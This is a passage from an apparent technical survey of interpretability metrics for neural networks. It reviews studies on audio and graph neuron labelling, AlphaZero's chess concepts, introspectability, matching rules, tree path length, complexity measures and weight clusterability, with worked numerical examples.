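*AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) applies a similar approach to networks that classify sounds. The closest equivalent to pixel labels would be timestamps showing when each sound occurs in a recording, but programs can produce these for only a small range of sounds. *AND* instead adapts CLIP-Dissect, which needs one activation per input and no labelled regions.

Wu and colleagues first had an audio model write a caption for every clip in ESC50, a collection of recordings in 50 categories such as "cow" and "water drops". CLIP's text encoder then rated how well each caption matched each category name. They gave each neuron the name whose ratings best matched its activations across the clips. They also tried a more direct method, in which CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound, compared the category names with the recordings themselves.

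Wu and colleagues tested both methods on the output neurons of three transformers, each with one output neuron per category. The three were AST and two versions of BEATs, one fully retrained on ESC50 and one with only its last layer trained on it.

| | Classification accuracy | Neurons named correctly from captions | Neurons named correctly from sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 95.0% | 100% | 96% |
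| BEATs, fully retrained | 89.75% | 76% | 74% |
| BEATs, last layer only | 84.75% | 58% | 46% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower results for BEATs to its classification errors, since a neuron that is active on the wrong clips is harder to name. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Wu and colleagues tried five matching rules for each method and reported the best result, which they could identify only because they knew the correct names.

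Hidden neurons have no correct names, so Wu and colleagues relied on human raters. They first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk but weren't satisfied with the descriptions, probably because it is hard to put into words what a group of sounds has in common, so they rated 120 neurons themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.24 for names chosen from captions, 2.73 for names chosen from sound and 3.49 for longer summaries by a language model. These scores call for caution because randomly chosen words scored 2.61 in Oikarinen and Weng's study of image units, and because the raters had also designed the method.

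For each of the 50 categories, Wu and colleagues removed the AST neurons whose labels included that category and measured how the network's outputs changed. With labels chosen from captions, the output for the target category fell by 7.18 on average and the outputs for the other categories by 7.41. These labels therefore didn't identify neurons with a special role in recognizing the category, although the same method had labeled all of AST's output neurons correctly. Choosing neurons whose written summaries mentioned the category worked better, with average drops of 10.73 for the target category and 6.83 for the others. In the version of BEATs with only its last layer trained, removing neurons chosen from their summaries had almost no selective effect, with drops of 0.65 and 0.55.

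Wu and colleagues also calculated the share of uninterpretable neurons in each layer. They sorted the sentences in the captions into 11 groups by meaning and called a neuron interpretable if the captions of at least four of its most activating clips had a sentence in the same group. The share of uninterpretable neurons fell in deeper layers of AST but stayed about the same across layers in the version of BEATs with only its last layer trained.

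A caption with several sentences can belong to several groups, which makes accidental agreement fairly likely. If each caption belonged to three of the 11 groups at random, at least four of five random clips would share a group more than 20% of the time. The differences between layers may still be real, but the percentages need to be compared with those for randomly chosen clips.

### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule joined by chemical bonds. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list using the numbers of the neighbouring nodes. A neuron therefore has one activation per node, much as a convolutional channel has one per position.

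Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, used this similarity to apply Mu and Andreas's formula search to graphs. Their basic concepts are properties such as "is a carbon atom", "is next to an oxygen atom" or "has more than five neighbours". A program can read these directly from the graph. The score for a neuron and a formula is

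score = IoU × (activation on nodes that fit the formula / total activation)

averaged over all graphs. Suppose a molecule has six atoms, and a neuron's activations on them are 4, 3, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The threshold selects the first two atoms, and the formula is true of the first three. The IoU is 2/3, and 7/8 of the activation falls on atoms that fit the formula, so the score is 0.58. The second factor lowers the score when much of the neuron's activation lies outside the concept, including activation too weak to pass the threshold.

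One of the networks predicts whether a molecule causes genetic mutations. It had a neuron for carbon rings and at least three for the NO₂ group, both of which chemists associate with mutation. Another network uses graphs of who worked with whom to tell film genres apart. Almost all its neurons had high scores, and many had a perfect score of 1, because the number of neighbours fully explained when they were active. One neuron responded to nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted as evidence for action films. Another responded to nodes with at most five and counted as evidence for romance. A person can predict exactly when these neurons will be active without knowing why the difference between five and seven neighbours should separate the genres.

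Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that their neurons are more interpretable than those in earlier studies of images and text, and suggest that this is because their networks have only three layers. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because Network Dissection always selects the top 0.5% of activations, while Xuanyuan and colleagues choose the threshold that gives each neuron the best match. Their concepts are also closer to the input. A graph network can count a node's neighbours by adding up a constant over them, whereas an image network needs many layers to recognize a bed.

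Longer training lowered the scores. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained networks for between one and 400 epochs. On the molecules, the networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs were equally accurate, but the neurons in the 100-epoch network were clearly more interpretable. The MIS of a ResNet-50 also declined during most of its training. High early scores could mean that networks learn simple rules first, but a barely trained graph network may also track the number of neighbours automatically. Scores for untrained networks would help separate these explanations.

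The neurons that mattered most to the predictions had middling scores of around 0.5. For the molecules, neurons with higher scores were more closely associated with correct predictions, but this relationship was weaker in a network that classifies online discussions. Like Mu and Andreas's results, this suggests that the link between interpretability and performance depends on the task and the available concepts.

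### Chess positions

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network receives the board as a set of eight-by-eight grids, one for each piece type, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Because the network is convolutional but its input is not a photograph, it is a useful test of whether the methods depend on photographs or on convolution.

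McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, took their concepts from chess theory. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as material, mobility and king safety. The researchers programmed another 116, including whether a player has both bishops. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, so they could calculate labels for hundreds of thousands of positions from human games without anyone labelling them by hand.

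They scored whole layers instead of single units. Each of the 20 layers they examined outputs 256 channels on 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. For each concept, they trained a linear model that predicts the concept's value from a weighted sum of these activations. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero. The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

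where c is the true value, ĉ is the prediction, c̄ is the average value, and the sums run over positions that the model wasn't trained on. A perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

The r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation was above 0.75 by the tenth layer. It had been very low early in training and began to rise substantially after about 16,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues repeated the calculation for networks saved throughout training, so the early networks serve as a baseline. They also trained linear models on the raw board and on random targets. The raw board is an important control because some concepts, such as the number of pieces, are easy to read from the input, so a high score for them is not evidence of what the network has learned.

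In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for differences in material unexpectedly peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear model can't extract. Scores from the last layer alone would not have shown the early peak.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for this, because its search looks ahead until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's network evidently does account for it, so these errors came from a real difference between the two programs.

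Like Fong and Vedaldi's combinations of channels, a score for a whole layer doesn't show whether any single unit has a meaning. Still, the penalty on the weights limits how many activations the model can use, and McGrath and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that channels specialize. They acknowledge that the network may represent something that tends to accompany a concept rather than the concept itself, and that no value of r² proves the concept is present.

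The follow-up study *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) did not need a list of concepts. It searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that another program could learn from examples and that were less typical of human games. To test whether people can understand and apply these concepts, the study had four leading grandmasters study chess puzzles instead of written descriptions.

### Introspectability

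*Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) proposed introspectability, a score for a whole network that also needs no concept list, only the class labels the network was trained on. A researcher averages each unit's activation over the inputs in each class, which gives one list of numbers per class. Introspectability is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between these lists, over all pairs of classes.

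Suppose a network has only two units. Their average activations are (4, 0) for cats, (4, 3) for dogs and (0, 5) for cars. The cosine distance is 0.2 between cats and dogs, 0.4 between dogs and cars, and 1 between cats and cars. The introspectability is the average of these distances, 1.6 / 3 = 0.53. A second version of the score gives more weight to pairs of classes with related meanings, such as cats and dogs.

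Carmichael and colleagues used the score to search for network designs that are both accurate and introspectable. On CIFAR-10, the best network from a search for accuracy alone was 87.7% accurate, and the median introspectability was 0.077. A search for both gave a best accuracy of 87.9% and a median introspectability of 0.196, but the median accuracy fell from 84.3% to 74.6%. Designs with more pooling layers, which merge neighbouring positions, tended to be more introspectable, while those with more convolutional layers tended to be more accurate.

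The score has some practical value. Carmichael and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and tried to find the mislabeled images by comparing each image's activations with the class averages. This worked better in networks with high introspectability.

But the score measures how well a network separates its classes, which isn't the same as how well people can understand it. Rotating a layer leaves all cosine distances unchanged, so the rotation that removed 80% of AlexNet's unique detectors would have no effect on introspectability. Some networks in the search had high scores even though their predictions were no better than guessing. Carmichael and colleagues also point out that adding layers the network never uses could raise the score. They tested only convolutional image classifiers, but the formula would work for any classifier, including a fully connected one.

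### Choosing a matching rule

Without masks, a researcher has two lists for each unit, one of its activations on every input and one of which inputs have the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues applied their two tests to rules for comparing such lists. The missing-label test removes a random half of a correct description's labels, and the extra-label test adds wrong labels until the total doubles. A sound rule should give nearly every unit a lower score in both tests.

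They also scored correct and incorrect descriptions of units with known functions, such as output units. The last column below shows how well each rule separated the two, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

| Matching rule | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Separation of correct and incorrect descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
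| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Most of the failures occur because units are rarely active and concepts rarely appear. Suppose a unit is active on ten of 10,000 inputs and a description fits exactly those ten. If the description also fitted ten other inputs, the IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5, but balanced accuracy would fall only to 0.9995, because the description would still be right about 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive inputs. The area under the ROC curve also barely penalises descriptions that are too broad when it measures how well the labels identify active inputs. When it measures how well the activations identify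 labelled inputs, it favours descriptions that are too narrow.

Correlation fails when strongly activating inputs make up half of the sample, as in Bills and colleagues' simulation score. It then behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found many errors in explanations with high simulation scores.

The choice of sample also affects some of the chess results. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues tested their linear models on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. A model that is right 95% of the time in both groups would score 0.90 on their scale, where guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. If the concept occurs in 1% of ordinary positions, then among 10,000 of them the same model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, for an IoU of 0.16.

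Correlation over all inputs, or over a representative sample, is the best default for data without masks. It did best in Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison and doesn't need a threshold for counting a unit as active. Cosine similarity was a close second, but it changes with a unit's average activation. IoU is still useful when the concept is a logical formula, as long as researchers also report how often each unit is active.

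## Scoring how simple a network's function is

A score can also measure how hard it is to follow a network's function, which is the rule that turns each input into an output. Such a score ignores the network's hidden units, so it requires no activation maps or labelled concepts. Most of these scores suit tables, whose columns already have names, so a researcher can apply them to a fully connected network that processes customer records.

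### Trees that imitate a network

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, measure how many decisions it takes to reproduce a network's predictions:

1. Run the network on a reference set of inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce these predictions, whether or not they are correct.
3. Count the decisions the tree makes for each input. The average is the score, called the average path length.

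Suppose a network receives two yes-or-no columns, low income and late payments, and predicts that a customer will default only if both are true. A decision tree that reproduces these predictions first checks income. If income isn't low, it predicts "no default" after one decision; otherwise it also checks for late payments. If the four combinations are equally common, the score is the average path length, (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 1.5. If the network predicted default when exactly one of the two was true, every customer would need both checks and the score would be 2. A network that gives everyone the same answer scores 0, so the score means little without the network's accuracy.

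Wu and colleagues considered counting the tree's nodes but preferred path length, because a tree that needs long branches for a few unusual inputs may still be quick to follow for most.

They also used the score in training by adding a penalty for long paths to the usual objective. Ordinary training requires calculating how a small change in each weight affects the penalty, which can't be done by fitting a tree, so they trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights.

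They first tried this on a fully connected network with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units that had to separate points above and below a parabola. At path lengths below 5, the penalty gave more accurate networks than two standard penalties on the size of the weights. The main experiments used recurrent networks on two medical datasets, one with hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and the other with records of 53,236 patients with HIV.

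For the sepsis outcomes, the area under the ROC curve was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with the standard penalties at path lengths of 2 to 10. For predicting low counts of an immune cell in HIV patients, the gain was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15. The networks also did better than decision trees of similar path length trained directly on the data. But every method did poorly at short path lengths at predicting whether HIV patients would take their medication as prescribed.

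A specialist in sepsis treatment examined two of the trees. He found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. This shows what a readable tree can reveal, but one specialist's reaction is weak evidence that path length measures understanding.

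The trees also matched the networks' predictions on only 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome. Agreement was lowest for death in hospital, the outcome with the odd predictions, so some of the oddities may come from the tree and not the network. However, Wu and colleagues measured that agreement on a network with half as many units as the one the specialist's tree imitated. Agreement also needs a baseline, because a tree that never predicts death will agree 90% of the time with a network that predicts death for 10% of patients.

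### Counting the steps a person must follow

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested whether people find it harder to follow models that take more steps. They counted the operations a program performs when it runs the model on one input. In a decision tree, each branching point takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. One of their example trees needs 17 operations for an input that passes five branching points and 32 for an input that passes ten.

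They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked with three models: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a fully connected network with only three units per hidden layer. The models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't rely on background knowledge.

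For each model, participants first calculated the output for a given input, using a worksheet that guided them through the arithmetic. They then predicted the output for a slightly changed input without a worksheet. Guessing would be right half the time on each task and, if the guesses were independent, a quarter of the time on both.

| | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
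| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants could calculate the neural network's output for the original input better than chance, but their answers for the changed input were not distinguishable from guessing. They evidently didn't learn how the network behaves by working through the steps. With the decision tree, people did equally well on both tasks. On the original input, the difference between the network and logistic regression was not statistically significant.

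The support for operation counts is more limited. People took longer when there were more operations, sometimes over 30 minutes for a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. The neural networks always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the results don't show whether people struggled with the number of operations or with the type of model. Slack and colleagues also cite six earlier studies of rule-based models, with 900 participants in total, in which greater complexity slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy.

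Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. Practical networks need far more, with about 38 million multiplications in AlexNet's first hidden fully connected layer alone. An operation count can show that AlexNet is too large to calculate by hand, but it is little help in judging which of two large networks is easier to understand.

But people may not need to follow every step. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports user tests, with over 2,100 responses, in which LIME helped people predict the behaviour of a classifier for tabular data. LIME approximates a model near one input with a simpler model.

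The number of steps also depends on what the reader already knows. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, propose a cognitive complexity score that takes this into account. They break an algorithm into operations that a given group of readers already understands, and score it as

CC = Σ exp(C + P + 1)

The sum runs over the operations. C is the number of conditions the reader must keep in mind during an operation, P is the number of earlier operations that feed directly into it, and the 1 stands for the operation itself.

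To calculate a shop's total revenue, a reader multiplies each price by the quantity sold and adds the results. The multiplication scores e¹ and the addition, which depends on it, scores e², for a total of 10.1. For a reader who knows the dot product, which combines both steps, the calculation is one operation and scores 2.7. Counting only items above $10 adds a condition that raises each exponent by one, so the scores rise from 10.1 to 27.5 and from 2.7 to 7.4.

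Lalor and Guo also scored two algorithms that recommend films. One adds a user's and a film's typical deviations to the average rating and scores 172 for all readers. The other searches for similar users and scores 360 for readers with school mathematics and 259 for those who know vectors. These results match what most people would expect, but they don't show whether the score predicts how well anyone understands an algorithm. The exponential function is an assumption, and Lalor and Guo say another nonlinear function could replace it.

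They claim the score applies to any algorithm, including deep neural networks. But repeating an operation adds nothing to the score, so for a reader who knows matrix multiplication, a fully connected layer would score the same with ten units as with ten thousand. A trained network and an untrained copy would also score the same, because they perform the same operations with different weights. The score therefore measures how hard it is to learn the procedure for running a network, not what a particular network has learned.

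### Features, interactions and curves

A network's predictions can be simple even when its calculation has millions of steps. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose three measures that need only a model's inputs and predictions. (In this context, a feature is an input column, not a direction found by a sparse autoencoder.) They split the model's function into

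f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + interactions

where f₀ is the average prediction and each of the p features has its own curve, called its main effect. The last term is everything the separate curves can't explain.

The curves plot accumulated local effects, a method from *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016). A researcher changes one feature in small steps, averages the resulting changes in prediction over inputs near each step, and adds up the averages.

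The first measure is the number of features the model uses. To test a feature, Molnar and colleagues replace its value with one from another row of the table. If any prediction changes, the model uses the feature.

The second is interaction strength, the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects miss:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − m(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

Here m(x) is the average prediction plus all the main effects. In the two-column network, the average output is 0.25. Low income raises the output by 0.5 on average, so its main effect is 0.25 for customers with low income and −0.25 for the others. Late payments have the same effect.

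| | Network's output | Main effects only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| Low income only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Late payments only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

Predictions from the main effects alone are off by 0.25 in every row, so the numerator is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The denominator is 3 × 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.75, so the interaction strength is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. For the network that predicts default when exactly one condition is true, the main effects are zero, so the interaction strength is 1.

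The third measure, main effect complexity, is the average number of parameters needed to approximate each feature's main effect with straight segments, weighted toward features whose effects vary more. A straight line scores 1, and a U-shaped curve made of two sloping segments scores 3.

Molnar and colleagues computed all three for seven kinds of model on four tables, though none of the models was a neural network. These are the results for some of the models on a table of superconducting materials with 81 features:

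| | Mean squared error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 337 | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Decision tree of depth two | 418 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Larger decision tree | 325 | 8 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 256 | 81 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| Random forest | 167 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The tree of depth two has almost the same interaction strength as the random forest, which combines many trees, yet a person can read the tree in seconds. Interaction strength alone is therefore a poor guide to how easy a model is to follow. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and can be high for short trees. The measures are better for judging how far to trust a plot of each feature's effect. These plots describe the model completely if there are no interactions, but when interactions are strong, a feature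 that raises the average prediction may lower it for some individuals.

The measures also show the tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predicted wine quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, with low error and low complexity. The most accurate model was off by 0.41 points on average and had an interaction strength of 0.64. Among the models whose main effects were all straight lines, the most accurate had no interactions and was off by 0.58 points on average.

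The number of features is probably the least useful of the three for a neural network. Training rarely sets all of a column's weights to exactly zero, so almost every column would change some prediction slightly and count as used. To allow for this, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose effective complexity, the smallest number of important features that someone must know to keep the expected error in predicting the model's output below a chosen tolerance. They define it for a single prediction and use an explanation method to rank the features, so a poor ranking can make the model look more complex than it is.

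### The cost of answering questions about a model

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues define simplicity by how much computation it takes to explain a prediction. They call one type of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer a given question about it more efficiently. They compare multilayer perceptrons, which are fully connected networks, with linear models and a class of diagrams that includes decision trees, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

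Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks for the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the model to accept it. This is easy to compute for a linear model: sort the answers by how many points changing each would add, then sum the gains from the largest until they cover the shortfall. If the application is 4 points short and changing three of the answers would add 5, 2 and 1 points respectively, changing the first is enough. If the gains were 3, 2 and 1 points, the applicant would need to change the first two.

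This shortcut fails for a multilayer perceptron, because the effect of changing one answer can depend on the others. With 40 inputs, there are 658,008 ways to change exactly five. Researchers can often avoid checking every combination, but nobody knows a method that is efficient for all networks.

| Question | Trees and similar diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
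| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer inputs settle the answer? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs settle the answer? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in P if some method solves it in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for the other classes, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. #P is the counterpart of NP for counting problems.

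All four questions are harder to answer for multilayer perceptrons than for trees, and the first three are also harder than for linear models. The fourth involves a count, which a computer can approximate efficiently for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer perceptrons. Neither trees nor linear models are clearly easier overall, since one question is easier for trees and another is easier for linear models.

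Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. Ordinary complexity classes can't distinguish these networks, because the problems are already hard for networks with a few layers. A finer analysis, which treats the number of changed inputs as small, shows that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. This result depends on an unproven assumption about the complexity classes and requires the weights to have limited precision.

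*Even-if Explanations* (2024) later extended the comparison to how much an input could change without changing the answer. It found that this is also easier to compute for linear models and tree-like diagrams than for multilayer perceptrons. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applied the approach to models that add up separate feature effects.

*Hard to Explain* (2024) complicates the ranking by requiring explanations to use only realistic inputs. An explanation is of little use if it relies on impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. But if a multilayer perceptron is used to identify realistic inputs, explaining even a tree or a linear model becomes about as hard as explaining a multilayer perceptron. Simple models may therefore be no easier to explain when the data are hard to describe.

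These proofs cover the worst case for types of model, so they don't give a score for any particular network. They also concern a computer's work, not a person's. A computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that would change the output of a decision tree with a million branches, but nobody could read the tree. Barceló and colleagues treat their results as a check on common beliefs about which models are interpretable, and the results mostly agree with those beliefs. They don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

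### Whether the simple description is accurate

A short tree is useful only if it behaves like the network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), a follow-up to *Beyond Sparsity*, addresses this by keeping the tree's accuracy setting fixed, so that a complicated function should produce a larger tree instead of a less accurate one. Other measures instead fix the form of the description and measure how much it misses. *How Much Can We See?* (2019) does this for plots of feature effects. *midr* (2025) builds a simple model from main effects and optional interactions between a few features, chosen to explain as much of the original model's variation as possible. It is better to report both size and error, because improving one can worsen the other.

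A good fit can still be misleading. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used LIME to explain one prediction of a decision tree whose rules they knew. When they replaced three randomly chosen features with meaningless values, LIME's R² (the share of variation it explained) rose from 0.13 to 0.39, but its explanation became worse, getting the direction of some effects wrong because one of the replaced features was important for that prediction.

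A network's simplicity score also depends on the form of the description. Suppose a network approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt. A person can state this rule as a single comparison, but a tree that checks one column at a time can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of decisions, so its average path length could be high. If the network's output is income minus debt, its interaction strength is 0 and its main effect complexity is 1, so Molnar and colleagues' measures would rate it as simple as possible. The tree of depth two has short paths, but those measures would rate it as more complex. Researchers should therefore choose the measure that matches the kind of explanation they intend to give, and avoid comparing networks on path length alone.

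The evidence doesn't support treating complexity and a lack of interpretability as the same thing, though the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) notes that researchers often do. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023), which also scores models by their features and interactions, warns that a model can score low on these measures and still be complex. It defends the approach with the more modest and more convincing claim that a model with few features, no interactions and effects that always point in the same direction is much easier to summarize.

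### Large inputs

A full decomposition of a function of p features has 2ᵖ − 1 terms besides the average, which is 2,047 for the 11 features in the wine data and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for the 81 features in the superconductor data. Even pairwise interactions become unmanageable for a small image, since 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) argues that people can understand a function as a whole only if it consists of parts that each depend on a few features.

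Molnar and colleagues avoid most of the computation by calculating only the main effects and treating everything else as one remainder. This makes their measures practical for large inputs, but not necessarily informative. The effect of one pixel depends almost entirely on the pixels around it, so interaction strength would probably be close to 1 for any useful image classifier. Interaction strength also can't distinguish a network with thousands of interactions between pairs of pixels from one in which all the pixels interact at once.

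Restricting the model helps when the data are tables. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) counts what a reader must inspect beyond one curve per feature. On its classification tables, a neural model called NODE-GA²M used an average of 97.7 interacting pairs, while the paper's own model, CALM, used 6.8 conditional interactions and 7.9 additional curves. The reader's work can therefore differ widely even between models built to be readable. The count is useful only because each curve shows a named column. *Beyond Sparsity* leaves inputs such as pixels to future work, and a short path through individual pixels would explain little, as with the tree for handwritten digits.

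### Simple functions with opaque calculations

Path length and the measures based on decomposition depend only on a network's inputs and outputs. Like introspectability, they wouldn't change if a researcher rotated a hidden layer and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate. This makes them convenient for fully connected networks, where it is often unclear which directions to score. But it also means they can't show whether the hidden units are understandable. Two networks would get the same scores even if one detected low income and late payments with two units and the other spread the same rule over 200 units whose other effects cancel out.

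This may not matter to someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, since the rule is the same in both networks. It matters more when the network receives inputs unlike those in the reference set. The 200 effects might stop cancelling out for a customer with an unusually high income, and a tree fitted to ordinary customers wouldn't show this. A larger and more varied reference set reduces this risk but can't cover every input.

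The alternative is to score the calculation itself, but the score then depends on how a researcher writes the calculation down. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes a classifier with 64 inputs and four outputs whose complexity falls from 2,096 to 1,824 and then to 1,744 as the researcher divides it into more natural parts.

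## Scoring a network's connections, circuits and response to interventions

Simplicity scores ignore a network's hidden units. Researchers can also score the calculation inside the network, either by reading its weights or by changing parts of it and measuring the effect on the output. These methods don't require images or activation maps, and for several of them a fully connected network is the simplest case.

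### Clusterability

A computer program is easier to understand if a person can study one part at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, look for similar parts in a network's weights. They treat each unit as a node in a graph and use the absolute value of the weight between two units as the strength of their connection. An algorithm called spectral clustering then divides the units into 12 clusters, so that strong connections mostly stay inside clusters. The score for this division is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

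n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

The sum runs over all clusters. W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the connections between cluster Xᵢ and the rest of the network. vol(Xᵢ) adds up the connection strengths of every unit in the cluster, so it counts connections within the cluster twice. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses from one cluster to another.

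Suppose units A and B feed into units C and D. The A–C and B–D connections each have a weight of 4, and the A–D and B–C connections each have a weight of 1. If the clusters are {A, C} and {B, D}, the connections between them have a total weight of 2, and each cluster has a volume of 10. The n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4.

If A instead had both strong connections and B had both weak ones, the best division into two clusters would have an n-cut of 5/13 + 5/7 = 1.10. The n-cut therefore depends on the weights' arrangement as well as their size. To isolate the effect of arrangement, Filan and colleagues compare each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer.

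In convolutional networks, each node is a channel, and the strength of a connection is the sum of the absolute filter weights that link two channels. Filan and colleagues leave out the input and the final fully connected layers. The table shows averages over five training runs. The first four rows are for networks trained on handwritten digits, and the last two are for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10.

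| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, with dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, with dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

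The fully connected networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies in every run, while the small convolutional networks were not. This reverses the usual situation, in which convolutional networks are easier to score. But when trained with a standard penalty on large weights and no pruning, the small convolutional networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, while most of the fully connected ones were not. Six large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, though sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.13, compared with an average of 4.19 for its copies.

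The method also works on networks that don't process images. Filan and colleagues trained a fully connected network to calculate 512 polynomials from two input numbers. After pruning, its n-cut was 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffled copies.

Unlike the Machine Interpretability Score, clusterability doesn't give high scores to networks that have learned nothing. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they couldn't learn, were no more clusterable before pruning than untrained networks. After pruning, they were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

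But when Filan and colleagues made the random dataset small enough to memorize, the n-cut after pruning was 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 for real digits under otherwise similar conditions. A network that has memorized random labels probably has no parts a person could name. A low n-cut is therefore a sign that the network has learned something, but not that its clusters are understandable.

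A researcher can also lower the n-cut without changing what the network does. In networks whose units replace negative values with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but can change the n-cut. Filan and colleagues standardize the scale of the weights when they train networks to be clusterable, which prevents this.

They found an easier way to produce clusterable networks. They assigned each hidden unit to one of ten groups before training and weakened the starting weights between groups. After training and pruning, a fully connected digit classifier had an n-cut of 5.75, with almost no loss of accuracy. The groups may not perform separate tasks, though, because the low n-cut may be left over from the starting weights.

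### Whether clusters have separate functions

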